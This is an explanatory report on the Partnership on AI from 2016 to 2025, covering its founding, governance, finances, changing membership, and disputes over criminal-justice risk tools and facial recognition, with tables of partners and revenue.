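# The Partnership on AI, 2016–2025: who joined, who left and what it changed

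## What the Partnership on AI was set up to do and how membership works

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a nonprofit organisation in San Francisco that brings technology companies together with universities, charities, rights groups and news organisations to agree on good practice in artificial intelligence. Its full name is the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society. Five large technology companies announced it in September 2016. It has since grown to more than a hundred member organisations, all of which PAI calls partners, whether or not they pay. PAI holds meetings, runs working groups and publishes research and recommendations. Each partner decides what to do with the recommendations.

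People who study governance call this kind of organisation a multistakeholder body, meaning one that companies, academics, civil society and others use to work out common positions. (Civil society means organisations outside government and business, such as rights groups, that speak for the public or part of it.) In *Regulating Reality*, Leibowicz (2025) borrows a fuller definition from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, in which participants from different sectors learn together towards a common goal, reach agreements by cooperating, and "consciously deal with power and conflict". The last condition is demanding for PAI because some of the participating companies build the technology under discussion and also help to fund PAI. Leibowicz worked on the two PAI projects that the paper examines.

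### The founding

Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Google, together with DeepMind, the London AI laboratory Google had bought two years earlier, announced the partnership on 28 September 2016 at IBM's Watson headquarters in New York. The idea came out of roughly a year of conversations among research scientists at the five companies, according to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* (2016). Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, became interim co-chairs, according to History of Information's *The Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society is Founded*. *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016) lists the other leaders, most of them also researchers: Francesca Rossi of IBM, Ralf Herbrich of Amazon, Greg Corrado of Google and Yann LeCun of Facebook.

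The companies had reason to reassure the public about AI. In March 2016 a DeepMind program had beaten a champion at the board game Go, and investors were putting record sums into AI start-ups. In *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, the Fortune journalist Parloff (2016) thought that the new body was at least partly meant to defuse public worry about AI. In their own press release, reprinted in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), the founders said they hoped to maximise AI's potential and spread its benefits widely. Both accounts could be true, but judging how much weight each deserves requires looking at what the companies did after the launch.

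Apple was not part of the launch. Horvitz told reporters that the founders were already talking to the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech giants form partnership to promote ethical AI development* (2016). Apple joined on 27 January 2017, and PAI gave it founder status.

Sources list five or six founders, depending on how they treat Apple and DeepMind. Parloff counts five, treating DeepMind as part of Google and leaving out Apple, which was not yet a member. PAI's 2026 timeline, *Progress Through Partnership*, also lists five. SiliconANGLE's *Apple joins ethical AI research group as founding member* (2017) counts Apple as the sixth. Suleyman's *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016) also lists six, but it leaves out Apple and counts DeepMind separately from Google. Leibowicz lists the same six as Suleyman and adds that Apple joined in 2017. Counting both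 Apple and DeepMind as separate founders gives seven.

### The aims, and the promise not to lobby

Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists four goals for PAI. It would develop and share best practice in the research, testing and use of AI; improve public understanding of the technology, including its drawbacks; offer an open forum where companies, experts and the public could discuss AI; and encourage uses of AI that benefit society. Partnership on AI's *About Us* adds that PAI meant to help "key stakeholders" gain the knowledge and resources to participate fully. Such help matters to a small charity taking part alongside the research division of a trillion-dollar company.

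In May 2017 PAI divided its work into seven "thematic pillars". The research institute Data & Society listed them when it joined, and PAI's own page explains the first six:

- Safety-critical AI covers systems in areas such as healthcare and transport, where an error can kill.
- Fair, transparent and accountable AI deals with hidden bias in data, and with systems that can explain their conclusions.
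- Collaborations between people and AI systems looks at tools that assist a doctor or a driver, and at how such a tool should convey its own uncertainty.
- AI, labor and the economy asks how to limit disruption to jobs and share the gains.
- Social and societal influences of AI takes in privacy, democracy, criminal justice and the manipulation of opinion.
- AI and social good promotes projects in fields such as education, housing and public health.
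- Special initiatives was a heading with no subject of its own, and it had gone from the list by the time of Partnership on AI's *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020).

Under its 2017 safety pillar, PAI promised work mostly on using AI in particular high-risk settings, such as hospitals and cars. A present-day reader may take "safety" to mean keeping control of very capable general-purpose systems. That wider concern was present in outline. The pillar included a call for systems to be "aligned with the ethics and preferences" of the people they affect, and the first of PAI's goals mentions "containment" among the qualities to study.

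The founders also stated in their press release that PAI "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies". eWeek's report of the joint statement was more guarded, with no lobbying "for the moment at least". In its later FAQ, PAI still says it is not a lobbying organisation, but adds that it hopes to be a resource for policymakers. In practice, the promise left room for PAI to tell governments what it thought they should do, which can be called advice rather than lobbying. In 2019 it recommended changes to visa rules so that AI researchers could travel more easily, and in 2025, by its own timeline, it contributed to the drafting of the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

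### How an organisation becomes a partner

Organisations can apply to join at any time of year. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* requires the board to approve every applicant, whether a company or a charity. Meeting the formal conditions has not always been enough to get in. In early 2020, PAI was considering new partners only "on a limited basis".

Once accepted, for-profit partners make an annual contribution. Nonprofit partners pay no dues, as Leibowicz notes, so a rights group with a tiny budget can attend the same meetings as Microsoft, though it still has to find the staff time.

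A new partner also takes on a moral commitment. The Verge's *Partnership on AI PAI welcomes first China Baidu member* (2018) reported that membership brings no legally binding promises, but that companies must "believe in and endeavor to uphold" eight tenets. McGill University's examples from the original list are protecting people's privacy and security, working on AI that people can understand and interpret, and promoting cooperation and openness among AI scientists. Because the wording requires only that companies "endeavor" to uphold the tenets, a company can fall well short of one and still maintain that it tried.

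After that, partners mostly meet, discuss and comment. PAI set up its first working groups in 2018, on subjects that included safety-critical AI, fairness and labour. In 2019 it held 25 workshops, and more than 200 people came to its annual meeting of partners in London. PAI also took partners to a museum and memorial on slavery and mass incarceration in Montgomery, Alabama, so that people who build AI could see the history behind the use of algorithms in criminal justice. A committee on AI and the media worked on Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition to build software that spots manipulated video. These activities give people outside the companies regular contact with company researchers, which they might otherwise struggle to get.

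### What a company pays

PAI's FAQ calls the companies' payments membership dues, while its governance page calls them charitable contributions, which is an important legal difference. PAI classes its "primary" corporate funding as general support, which a company gives without receiving goods or services and without tying the money to a project. This is meant to stop companies from using their money to steer particular programmes. But because the rule covers only "primary" funding, a company could also fund a specific project that it liked, as DeepMind did in 2020 when it paid for a PAI research fellowship on diversity and inclusion. That fellowship hardly looks like an attempt to distort PAI's findings, but the rule on general support does not by itself prevent such an attempt.

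The annual report for 2019 allows a rough estimate of the size of the contribution. PAI projected revenue of $8.14 million for that year, and the report names 23 for-profit partners. Had those companies supplied every dollar, the average would have been

$8,140,000 ÷ 23 ≈ $354,000.

The true average must have been lower, because foundations also gave money. An older Partnership on AI governance page lists six of them as funders, including the Ford, MacArthur and Knight foundations. The projection was also too high. The tax data in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* show actual 2019 revenue of $6,144,178, so the average was at most about $267,000. If foundations gave a third of that revenue (a figure chosen only for illustration), the average company paid about $178,000.

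Even the lower ceiling is only a rough guide, for two reasons. First, it is an average, and PAI may well have asked for very different amounts from Google and from small start-ups such as Cogitai. Second, the founding companies began with grants that covered several years. PAI took in $7.5 million and spent $0.8 million in 2017, then took in $10.2 million and spent $3.0 million in 2018. That would fit founders' grants being recorded early, in which case 2019 revenue understates what founders were paying per year of membership. The estimate therefore gives only an order of magnitude, at most the low hundreds of thousands of dollars for an average company. The founders could easily afford that, but it could matter to other members. Baidu, the Chinese search company that joined in 2018, later complained about the cost.

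### The board and its limits

PAI's bylaws require the board to have as many directors from nonprofit organisations as from companies. The founders had planned for ten directors, five of them from the companies. Apple's entry made it twelve. According to MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017), the first six independent directors were:

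- Dario Amodei of OpenAI
- Subbarao Kambhampati of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence
- Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley
- Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union
- Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation
- Jason Furman of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank

Google and DeepMind share one board seat, which rotates between them each year. According to Partnership on AI's *PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors* (2018), each founding company still had a term-limited representative on the board.

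The directors approve PAI's overall research plan and strategy and oversee its finances, but they may not decide the content or conclusions of individual projects. According to PAI's governance page, this is because directors should not be able to dictate findings, even when the findings run against the founding companies' profits. The rule protects reports that staff have already begun, but it does much less to protect awkward lines of research that the board never approves, because the directors choose the strategy.

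Equal numbers also depend on who counts as a nonprofit. Amodei took one of the independent seats on behalf of OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit laboratory. The annual report for 2019 lists OpenAI among the for-profit partners, though Amodei had left the board by then. Sears came from a foundation that helped to fund PAI. The chair stayed with the founding companies for years. Horvitz held it until October 2023, when Jerremy Holland of Apple took over, with vice chairs from the BBC and Meta (Partnership on AI, 2023). The companies and the nonprofit directors each had half the seats, so neither group could outvote the other, and none of this shows that the companies controlled the board.

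PAI's publications come out under its own name. According to its governance page, partners "collectively contribute, but never individually dictate", so no single company can veto a paper. Nor does a paper commit the partners to its conclusions. In 2019, for example, PAI published a report on the software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It called for minimum requirements to be met before courts continued using the software, but partners did not have to adopt that view. When PAI wants companies to endorse a document, it has to ask them one by one, as it did for its 2023 framework on AI-generated media, which began with ten named supporters. Leibowicz describes even that framework as voluntary.

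### Who can do what

A company that joins can help shape guidance for its own industry, hear objections from informed critics before they appear in the press, and point to its membership as a sign of good faith. It can also argue against a recommendation during drafting and ignore it after publication.

A charity can join the same discussions without paying. It can argue its case to people who design the products, and it has allies on half of the board. If a company ignores it, the charity can criticise the company in public or resign, but if it resigns it loses the access it joined for.

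PAI had 38 staff in 2020, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023). They can convene the partners, choose the evidence, and publish conclusions that a founding company may dislike. But they rely on companies for part of their budget, and the governance page describes no penalty for a partner that ignores what they publish. A company can therefore help draft a recommendation in a working group and still ship its product unchanged, and neither the board, the staff nor the other partners can make it follow the recommendation.

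## What the partner lists show about growth and departures

PAI reached 142 partners in June 2026, the highest total in its published figures, but it did not grow steadily. Between January 2020 and late 2021, ten of the 23 companies disappeared from its partner list. Fifteen new partners joined in the same period, most of them charities and university groups, so the total hardly changed.

### Totals from 2016 to 2026

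The table combines PAI's announcements of new partners with the lists in its annual reports and on its website.

| Date | Partners | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2016 | 5 | Founding companies, with DeepMind as part of Google |
| May 2017 | 32 | 22 joined |
| October 2017 | 53 | 21 joined |
| October 2018 | more than 70 | Press report |
| September 2019 | 100 | 11 joined |
| January 2020 | "over 100" | Annual report, which prints 94 names |
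| February 2021 | 98 | Annual report, with 98 names |
| Late 2021 | 95 | Annual report and old website |
| May 2022 | over 100 | 6 joined |
| March 2024 | 119 | Annual report, without news organisations |
| End of 2024 | 128 | Annual report, which prints 118 names |
| End of 2025 | 141 | Names in the annual report, 13 of them new |
| June 2026 | 142 | PAI's website |

The Partnership on AI announced new partners in May 2017 and reported a total of 53 that October. The 2018 figure comes from Udemans's *Baidu becomes first Chinese firm to join US-based group*. The Partnership's *New Partners To Bolster Perspective For Responsible AI* reported exactly 100 partners in September 2019, and its *Our Partners* gives the latest count.

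The figure of 100 looks slightly too high. The annual report that opens with Partnership on AI's *Letter from the Founding Executive Director* (2020) came out four months later and lists only 94 names. Six organisations that had joined in 2017 are missing: eBay, SAP, Zalando, Nvidia, Human Rights Watch and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor. Adding them back gives exactly 100. That may be a coincidence, but it could also mean that the earlier count added new partners without subtracting those that had left.

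The 2024 total has the opposite problem. Partnership on AI's *Principles to Practice* (2025) gives a total of 128 partners but lists only 118. The next year's list includes ten organisations that are missing from this one but did not join in 2025. Eight are grant-making foundations, such as Ford, MacArthur and Skoll, and the others are the Future of Life Institute and Meedan, a nonprofit that works on online misinformation. If PAI counted these ten in 2024 without listing them, that would explain the total of 128. Adding the 13 newcomers mentioned in Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* then gives 141, the number of names in that report's list.

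Every name on the 2024 list is still there a year later, so PAI appears to have lost nobody in 2025. The arithmetic also makes it likely that the foundations on the 2025 list are there as partners, not because PAI confused its donors with its members. Omidyar Network (2024) announced that it was joining as a partner, seven years after it first joined. Without the eight funders, the list still has 133 partners, far more than the 95 in 2021.

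### When nonprofits became the majority

In early 2017 PAI had seven companies, counting DeepMind separately, and three nonprofit partners: the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and OpenAI. Eight companies and 14 nonprofits joined in May, bringing the totals to 15 companies and 17 nonprofits. If OpenAI had been counted as a company, there would have been 16 of each. In October, 17 of the 21 new partners were nonprofits, which gave nonprofits a clear majority however OpenAI was counted.

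OpenAI is hard to classify in later years too. PAI still classed it as a company in February 2021, but PAI's *Meeting the Moment* (2024) lists it under civil society. The counts below include it as a company from 2020 onwards. They also include The New York Times as a company throughout, although PAI moved it to a separate media category in 2021. The BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and the Associated Press count as nonprofits.

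| Up to | Companies that joined | Companies that disappeared | Companies on the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2017 | Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft | none | 7 |
| October 2017 | Accenture, Affectiva, Cogitai, eBay, Element AI, Intel, McKinsey, Nvidia, Salesforce, SAP, Sony, Zalando | none | 19 |
| January 2020 | Baidu, EY, Health Catalyst, New York Times, PayPal, Samsung, SoftBank; OpenAI reclassified | eBay, Nvidia, SAP, Zalando | 23 |
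| February 2021 | Adobe, Essence Global | Baidu, Cogitai, Element AI, EY, Health Catalyst, PayPal, Salesforce | 18 |
| Late 2021 | none | Accenture, Affectiva, SoftBank | 15 |
| March 2024 | Allen & Overy, Capital One, Credo AI, Inflection, Interpublic, Intuit, Prolific | Essence Global, New York Times (see below) | 20 |
| End of 2024 | IKEA, Mastercard | Inflection, McKinsey, Samsung | 19 |
| End of 2025 | Invisible Technologies, JPMorganChase, Resaro | none | 22 |

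Companies made up 24% of the names on the partner list in January 2020 and 16% in late 2021. Their share was still 16% in 2025, so companies have joined about as fast as other partners since late 2021.

The last figure would be 24 if it included two borderline cases: Sama, which supplies workers who label training data, and Fairly AI, which sells tools for checking AI systems. PAI placed both under civil society in its 2023 report, and the table uses the same classification.

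### The old website's list and the 2025 list

An undated list on PAI's old website shows the membership just before the recent growth. It has 93 names and omits Facebook and Google, but both appear on the lists before and after it, so the right number is almost certainly 95. The names match those PAI printed in February 2021, minus Accenture, Affectiva and SoftBank. It includes none of the six nonprofits that, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, joined in May 2022. The list must therefore date from between those two months.

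Partnership on AI's *Creating Impact Through Community* (2021) also reports 95 partners, so late 2021 is the best guess for the date of the website's list. However, the report counts 15 industry partners outside media, three of them in Asia, while the website lists 14, of which only Samsung and Sony are Asian. Either PAI classified one partner differently or the two lists are some weeks apart.

Of those 95 partners, 87 are still on the 2025 list, some under new names (Facebook is now Meta). Eight have gone:

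- The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had disappeared by March 2024.
- The Center for Human Rights Science at Carnegie Mellon University had gone by the same date.
- First Draft, which worked against misinformation, closed in 2022.
- Essence Global, an advertising agency, merged with another agency, MediaCom, in 2023.
- The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, was off the list by March 2024. The university closed it that April.
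- McKinsey was on the list in March 2024 but not in the report for 2024.
- Samsung disappeared in the same interval.
- The New York Times is hard to date, because PAI's March 2024 list omits all news organisations, including the BBC, which then had a seat on PAI's board. The newspaper was missing by the time of the report for 2024.

First Draft and Essence Global stopped existing as separate organisations. The Future of Humanity Institute also closed, but its name disappeared from PAI's lists before it formally did so. The remaining five names disappeared too, and the lists give no reason.

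The losses of 2020 were heavier. Eleven of the 94 partners on the January 2020 list had gone by February 2021. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned publicly in October 2020, and Baidu left after complaining about the cost. Doteveryone, a British think tank, closed that year. Sony bought the start-up Cogitai, and ServiceNow bought another, Element AI. The departures of Amnesty International, EY, Health Catalyst, PayPal, Salesforce and UNI Global Union, a federation of trade unions, are unexplained. Three companies left in 2021, including Affectiva, which also had a new owner.

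An unexplained absence is weak evidence of a quarrel. A company may stop paying because its budget shrank, or because the one employee who went to the meetings changed jobs. It may also stay involved without being a partner. Salesforce has not been on a partner list since January 2020, yet PAI's 2025 report quotes Salesforce's chief ethics officer praising "our collaboration" on a PAI committee on business uses of AI. Christina Colclough, who spoke for UNI Global Union in the report for 2019, joined PAI's board in 2025 from her own organisation, The Why Not Lab.

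The departures of rights groups are harder to put down to chance. Four of the best-known organisations in the field have left. Human Rights Watch had gone by January 2020, Amnesty International and Access Now by February 2021, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation by March 2024. The ACLU, ARTICLE 19, WITNESS and the Center for Democracy and Technology all stayed, and newer partners include Data Privacy Brazil and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. PAI has therefore kept some rights groups but lost several that campaign internationally and could have put pressure on its corporate members from outside.

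Comparing the lists misses any organisation that joined and left between two of them. Inflection, an AI start-up that Mustafa Suleyman co-founded after leaving Google, was nearly missed this way. It appears only on the list from March 2024, the month in which Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff.

### Who took the companies' places

Ten of the 23 companies that were partners in January 2020 remained in 2025. These were all the founding companies plus Intel, OpenAI and Sony. Twelve other companies had joined by then.

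Six of those twelve mainly use AI rather than make it: Capital One, JPMorganChase, Mastercard, IKEA, the advertising group Interpublic and the law firm A&O Shearman (formerly Allen & Overy). Their arrival changed the balance between technology firms and other companies only slightly, because the five companies from outside the technology industry on the January 2020 list (Accenture, EY, McKinsey, PayPal and The New York Times) have all gone. On this rough division, technology firms went from 18 to 16 and other companies from five to six.

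The larger change is in the kind of technology firm that belongs to PAI. It lost Baidu, Salesforce, Samsung and SoftBank, and gained two large software companies, Adobe and Intuit, and four much smaller specialists. Credo AI sells software for managing AI risks, Resaro tests AI systems, Prolific recruits people for research and data collection, and Invisible Technologies helps developers train their models. These firms know a lot about how companies build and check AI, but they do not decide whether a leading model is ready for release.

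Several companies that do make such decisions are absent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is not on any of the lists from 2020 to 2025, even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, represented OpenAI on PAI's first board. Elon Musk's xAI has never appeared either. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, joined in October 2017 and had left by January 2020. No Chinese developer has been on a list since Baidu left. PAI's nearest link to Chinese developers is Concordia AI, a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore that advises AI companies on safety. It joined in 2025, according to PAI, as did the Korea AI Safety Institute, a public body that evaluates the risks of AI models.

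Of the 54 partners that joined between the old website's list and the 2025 report, 11 are companies, eight are foundations, and the other 35 are charities, research centres, public bodies and similar groups. Growth in the total is therefore very weak evidence that PAI reaches more of the companies that build AI.

### The board

By December 2025 the board had grown from 12 members to 17. Jerremy Holland of Apple was the only director left from those listed for 2017 in ProPublica's copies of PAI's tax data. The ACLU, Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI had kept seats but changed their representatives.

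Francesca Rossi had represented IBM on the board since the start, and nobody from IBM was on it after she stepped down. Capital One had a seat, held by Premkumar Natarajan, who had already served in 2020 and 2021, when he worked for Amazon.

Some companies also changed the kind of person they sent. Natasha Crampton, who runs Microsoft's responsible AI office, took over the company's seat from Eric Horvitz, a researcher. At Meta, Rob Sherman, a policy executive, followed Joelle Pineau, who had led AI research. People in jobs like Crampton's and Sherman's may be better placed to turn a PAI recommendation into company policy, but they are probably further from the researchers whose conversations led to PAI.

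PAI's rule of equal numbers of company and non-company directors has become harder to check. Its 2023 report lists 14 directors, seven of them from Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, IBM, Intel, Meta and Microsoft. The other seven included Brittany Smith of OpenAI. If OpenAI counts as a nonprofit, the board was evenly split; if it counts as a company, companies led by eight to six. In December 2025, nine directors came from nonprofits, universities and the BBC, and seven from companies, including OpenAI. The remaining director, Lama Nachman, had represented Intel in 2023 but was now listed without an affiliation. Even if she is counted with the companies, they were outnumbered nine to eight.

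### Revenue

PAI's income has not followed its membership. The tax data give these figures in millions of dollars:

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 7.45 | 0.83 | 6.63 |
| 2018 | 10.25 | 2.99 | 13.89 |
| 2019 | 6.14 | 7.25 | 12.78 |
| 2020 | 7.72 | 8.48 | 12.02 |
| 2021 | 6.02 | 8.48 | 9.56 |
| 2022 | 6.58 | 8.00 | 8.14 |
| 2023 | 6.46 | 8.00 | 6.59 |
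| 2024 | 9.02 | 8.37 | 7.24 |

PAI spent more than it took in every year from 2019 to 2023. The shortfalls total $7.3 million, more than half of the reserves it had built up by the end of 2018. Some of this was to be expected, given the founders' early multi-year grants, but PAI could not have continued at that rate for much more than four years after 2023.

In 2024 revenue rose by 40% and PAI ran a surplus again. The number of companies did not rise that year, so the extra money must have come from larger payments, from foundations or from other income, which included $523,000 in rent. In its report for 2024, PAI attributed 80% of revenue to companies and 14% to philanthropy, so companies contributed roughly $7.2 million.

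According to the Partnership on AI, companies' share of its revenue fell to 53% in 2025, and philanthropy supplied the other 47%. The Partnership gives only percentages, so foundations may have given much more, companies may have given less, or both. If total revenue stayed at the 2024 level, companies gave about $4.8 million, a third less than the year before, even though three more had joined.

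## Why partners left, and why some critics stayed

Few of the organisations that left PAI gave a reason in public. The two clear exceptions are Baidu, which blamed the cost, and Access Now, which published a resignation letter. There is also a detailed account of an argument at the MIT Media Lab about whether to leave, though the lab stayed.

### The Media Lab and California's bail law

In 2018 California passed S.B. 10, a law to replace cash bail with risk assessment tools. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), every county would have to rate each arrested person as being at low, medium or high risk of missing court or committing another crime that endangered the public. The state's Judicial Council drafted rules on how judges should use the results and asked for comments.

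That November, PAI staff invited academic partners to help write a joint statement to the council. Rodrigo Ochigame, then a graduate researcher in the Media Lab's AI ethics group, described the episode in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019). Ochigame and three colleagues had concluded from their own research that courts should not adopt the tools at all, but PAI's draft set out conditions for using them responsibly. One colleague complained that the draft presented bias as a technical problem, to be "solved with better data sets".

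In December the researchers urged the lab's director, Joichi Ito, to quit PAI. Ochigame wanted nonprofit and academic partners to leave, publicly explain why and "form a counter alliance". A colleague suggested giving the money the lab spent on PAI to groups already working on criminal justice.

Ito seems to have agreed with much of the complaint. He wrote to David Siegel, a hedge fund manager, that PAI's people "water down stuff we try to say" against tools that did not seem to work. In January 2019 he and Mustafa Suleyman, PAI's founding co-chair, talked with the researchers about how the promotion of AI ethics had turned into "whitewashing", although both men said they had started with nobler intentions. The lab stayed anyway, and Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) still lists it.

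This is one side's account, as neither Ito nor Suleyman answered requests for comment. Ochigame also disclosed having volunteered with Critical Resistance, a prison abolition group that was campaigning against the tools. But Ochigame quotes the emails directly, and Ito's message to Siegel is hard to interpret any other way.

Ochigame thought the lab could afford to leave PAI because it ran a large AI ethics fund jointly with Harvard. An outside evaluation by Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022) casts some doubt on this. The fund had raised $26 million, but $20 million of that came from two technology investors: Reid Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board, and Pierre Omidyar, whose philanthropic investment firm had joined PAI in 2017. The lab's own annual grants from the fund covered only 2017 and 2018. Those grants were therefore close to running out when Ito's staff asked him to leave PAI, and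 he was describing Siegel as a "potential funder".

Ochigame argues more broadly in The Intercept that companies can accept voluntary principles and mild laws that require technical adjustments, but tend to oppose laws that restrict or ban a technology. If companies fund the discussion at a body like PAI, a demand for a ban is likely to become a list of adjustments, and the names of nonprofit members such as MIT and the ACLU make that list look independent. One of Ochigame's colleagues wrote that no nonprofit "has any power in PAI".

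The colleague was formally wrong, because the ACLU had a seat on PAI's board. But directors are not allowed to decide what papers conclude, so the seat was little help to a partner that disliked a draft.

### What PAI went on to publish

If Ochigame was right, PAI's finished work should read like advice on buying better software, and some of it does. Its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, which grew out of the S.B. 10 project, lists ten "minimum requirements" for responsible use and treats improving the tools as a legitimate option. But PAI also wrote that it did not believe any existing tool would meet proper standards on all ten, and that courts could stop using the tools in detention decisions until someone showed that the tools had overcome these problems.

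Some of the requirements would be very hard to meet. The first is that a tool's training data must measure what the tool is supposed to predict. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit a serious crime, but developers mostly have records of arrests. Police arrest black Americans for possessing marijuana much more often than white Americans, although the two groups use it at similar rates, so a tool trained on arrest records partly reflects policing. PAI thought fixing this would require collecting a lot of new data.

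Better data would not settle what counts as fair, either. One definition is that a given score should correspond to the same chance of rearrest in every group. Another is that people who would not be rearrested should be equally likely to get a high-risk score, whatever their group. A tool generally cannot satisfy both when groups have different rearrest rates.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a tool gives everyone a risk of either 60% or 20%, and both figures are accurate in each of two groups. In group A, 50 of every 100 people would be rearrested, so the tool must give 75 of them the higher score:

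0.6 × 75 + 0.2 × 25 = 50.

In group B the number is 30, so only 25 people get the higher score:

0.6 × 25 + 0.2 × 75 = 30.

Of the 50 people in group A who would not be rearrested, 30 (60%) get the higher score. In group B, 10 of 70 (14%) do. The scores are equally accurate for both groups, yet people who would not be rearrested are about four times as likely to get the higher score if they are in group A.

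PAI called the choice between such definitions a legal, policy and ethical question as well as a technical one. It also advised legislatures to compare the tools, where possible, with other reforms and not only with judges working unaided.

According to The Intercept, PAI's staff responded to the critics by adding to the text that many experts thought a score alone could never justify detaining someone without an individual hearing. Ochigame called this a "meek concession" and said it was easy to make because none of the large companies in PAI sold pretrial tools.

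PAI was blunter the next year. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread through American prisons, Attorney General William Barr told the Bureau of Prisons which federal prisoners to consider for home confinement. One factor was their score on PATTERN, a tool for predicting rearrest, and anyone who scored above "minimum" risk would not get priority. On 30 April PAI published *Why PATTERN Should Not Be Used* by Fogliato, Xiang and Chouldechova (2020), who objected that PATTERN mixed up the risk of arrest for minor offences with danger to the public, that nobody had tested it on prisoners released early in a pandemic, and that it took no account of illnesses such as diabetes. PAI later noted in *Taking a Stand Against AI Misuse* that an earlier version of PATTERN had put 30% of white men in the minimum category but only 7% of African American men.

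This was a public demand that the government stop using an algorithm for a particular purpose, so it counts against the idea that PAI could only recommend adjustments. But the demand was limited. In its introduction to the paper, PAI allowed that PATTERN might still be useful for its original purpose of guiding rehabilitation programmes, and said that the text did not reflect the views of any particular member. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights had made much the same complaint to Barr about four weeks earlier, and PAI did not mention any change in policy in its later account of the episode.

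In California, a referendum campaign paid for by the bail bond industry put S.B. 10 on hold, but courts kept using risk assessment tools. According to the Judicial Council of California (2025), developers or courts must validate each tool at least every three years, and an official report gives its accuracy by race and gender. PAI had asked for regular audits in 2019, but this is weak evidence that it influenced the rules, because civil rights groups had also pressed the council for tighter ones. Those who wanted the tools abolished did not succeed. In its *Senate Floor Alert* (2025), the council opposed a bill partly because it would remove the option to use them.

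So Ochigame underestimated how critical PAI would be of risk assessment. But the explanation based on the companies' interests is still plausible, because neither paper threatened a product that mattered to PAI's founders. Facial recognition, which was central to Access Now's departure, is a better test of that explanation.

### Baidu and the cost of membership

Baidu joined the Partnership on AI (PAI) in October 2018 as its first Chinese member. PAI called this the beginning of its "entrance into China" and promised to add more members there. Terah Lyons, PAI's executive director, said that any conversation about the future of AI without China was incomplete. Baidu's president, Ya-Qin Zhang, wanted to share the company's insights and learn from its peers abroad. Baidu's AI specialists were to join PAI's working groups.

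Baidu had left by June 2020. Lyons said the company had cited a weaker financial outlook, according to IndiaAI, an Indian government website. Baidu said it still shared PAI's vision and was "in discussions about renewing our membership". Lyons said Baidu hoped to return in 2021.

Outside analysts thought politics was a more likely explanation. The United States had put several Chinese AI companies on a list that restricts their dealings with American firms, and had tightened limits on Huawei's access to advanced chips. The two governments were also arguing over the pandemic, Hong Kong and the treatment of Uyghurs. A seat on an American-led body may have looked less useful and more awkward to Baidu than it had in 2018.

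Baidu, with billions in revenue, could almost certainly afford the contribution, which was probably a few hundred thousand dollars at most. But companies often cut small expenses when they see little return. Six other companies, none of them Chinese, dropped off PAI's list between January 2020 and February 2021. Two had been bought, but the other four departures suggest that geopolitics was not the only reason companies left in that period.

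Baidu never rejoined, which counts against the budget explanation, since a temporary squeeze should have passed. The evidence for the political explanation is still circumstantial. It rests on timing and the general state of US-China relations, and no known statement from inside Baidu supports it. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that political tension lowered the value of membership until even a modest fee was hard to justify. In its statement, Baidu did not object to how PAI worked.

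### Access Now and facial recognition

Access Now's departure was a protest. The digital rights group joined in 2019 and resigned on 13 October 2020, after about a year.

When Access Now announced that it was joining PAI, it said it wanted a balanced mix of business and civil society, and hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights. It said ethical principles could "only be a first step" and governments would have to back them with binding safeguards. PAI could not enforce anything, so some disappointment was likely from the start.

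Access Now wrote in its resignation letter that there was "an increasingly smaller role for civil society to play within PAI", but gave no examples. Nonprofits made up more than half of the partners and their share was growing, but they could still have little influence. Outsiders cannot easily check how much they had because, as VentureBeat (2020) reported, PAI rarely disclosed which partners had contributed to its policy papers.

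Access Now's most damaging complaint in the letter was that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies", or that PAI got them to consult civil society systematically. Lyons replied that changing industry practice takes time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. She said companies had already made some "incremental choices" because of PAI, and she expected more results over the next year. Her main example was Facebook and Microsoft's part in the deepfake detection challenge. She also mentioned work on fairness, but would not name the companies involved.

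Lyons had a fair point that a year was a short time in which to judge PAI, but her evidence was thin. A company can support a competition to build software that detects fake videos without changing its own products, and nobody outside could check a claim about unnamed companies. Lyons did not stay to see the results she had predicted. She stepped down on 31 January 2021, citing a new opportunity and personal commitments in *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair*.

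The remaining disagreement was about bans. Access Now wanted governments to outlaw facial recognition and other biometric technology that makes mass surveillance possible, and it accepted that PAI "cannot match" this position. PAI had published a paper on facial recognition that February to give policymakers, journalists and the public a shared language, according to Partnership on AI's *Industry and Civil Society Organizations Demystify Facial Recognition Systems* (2020). The paper explains, for example, the differences between finding a face in a picture, checking that a person is who they claim to be, and identifying an unknown person. Access Now had praised it at the time as "an important contribution to the debate" in a comment that PAI published.

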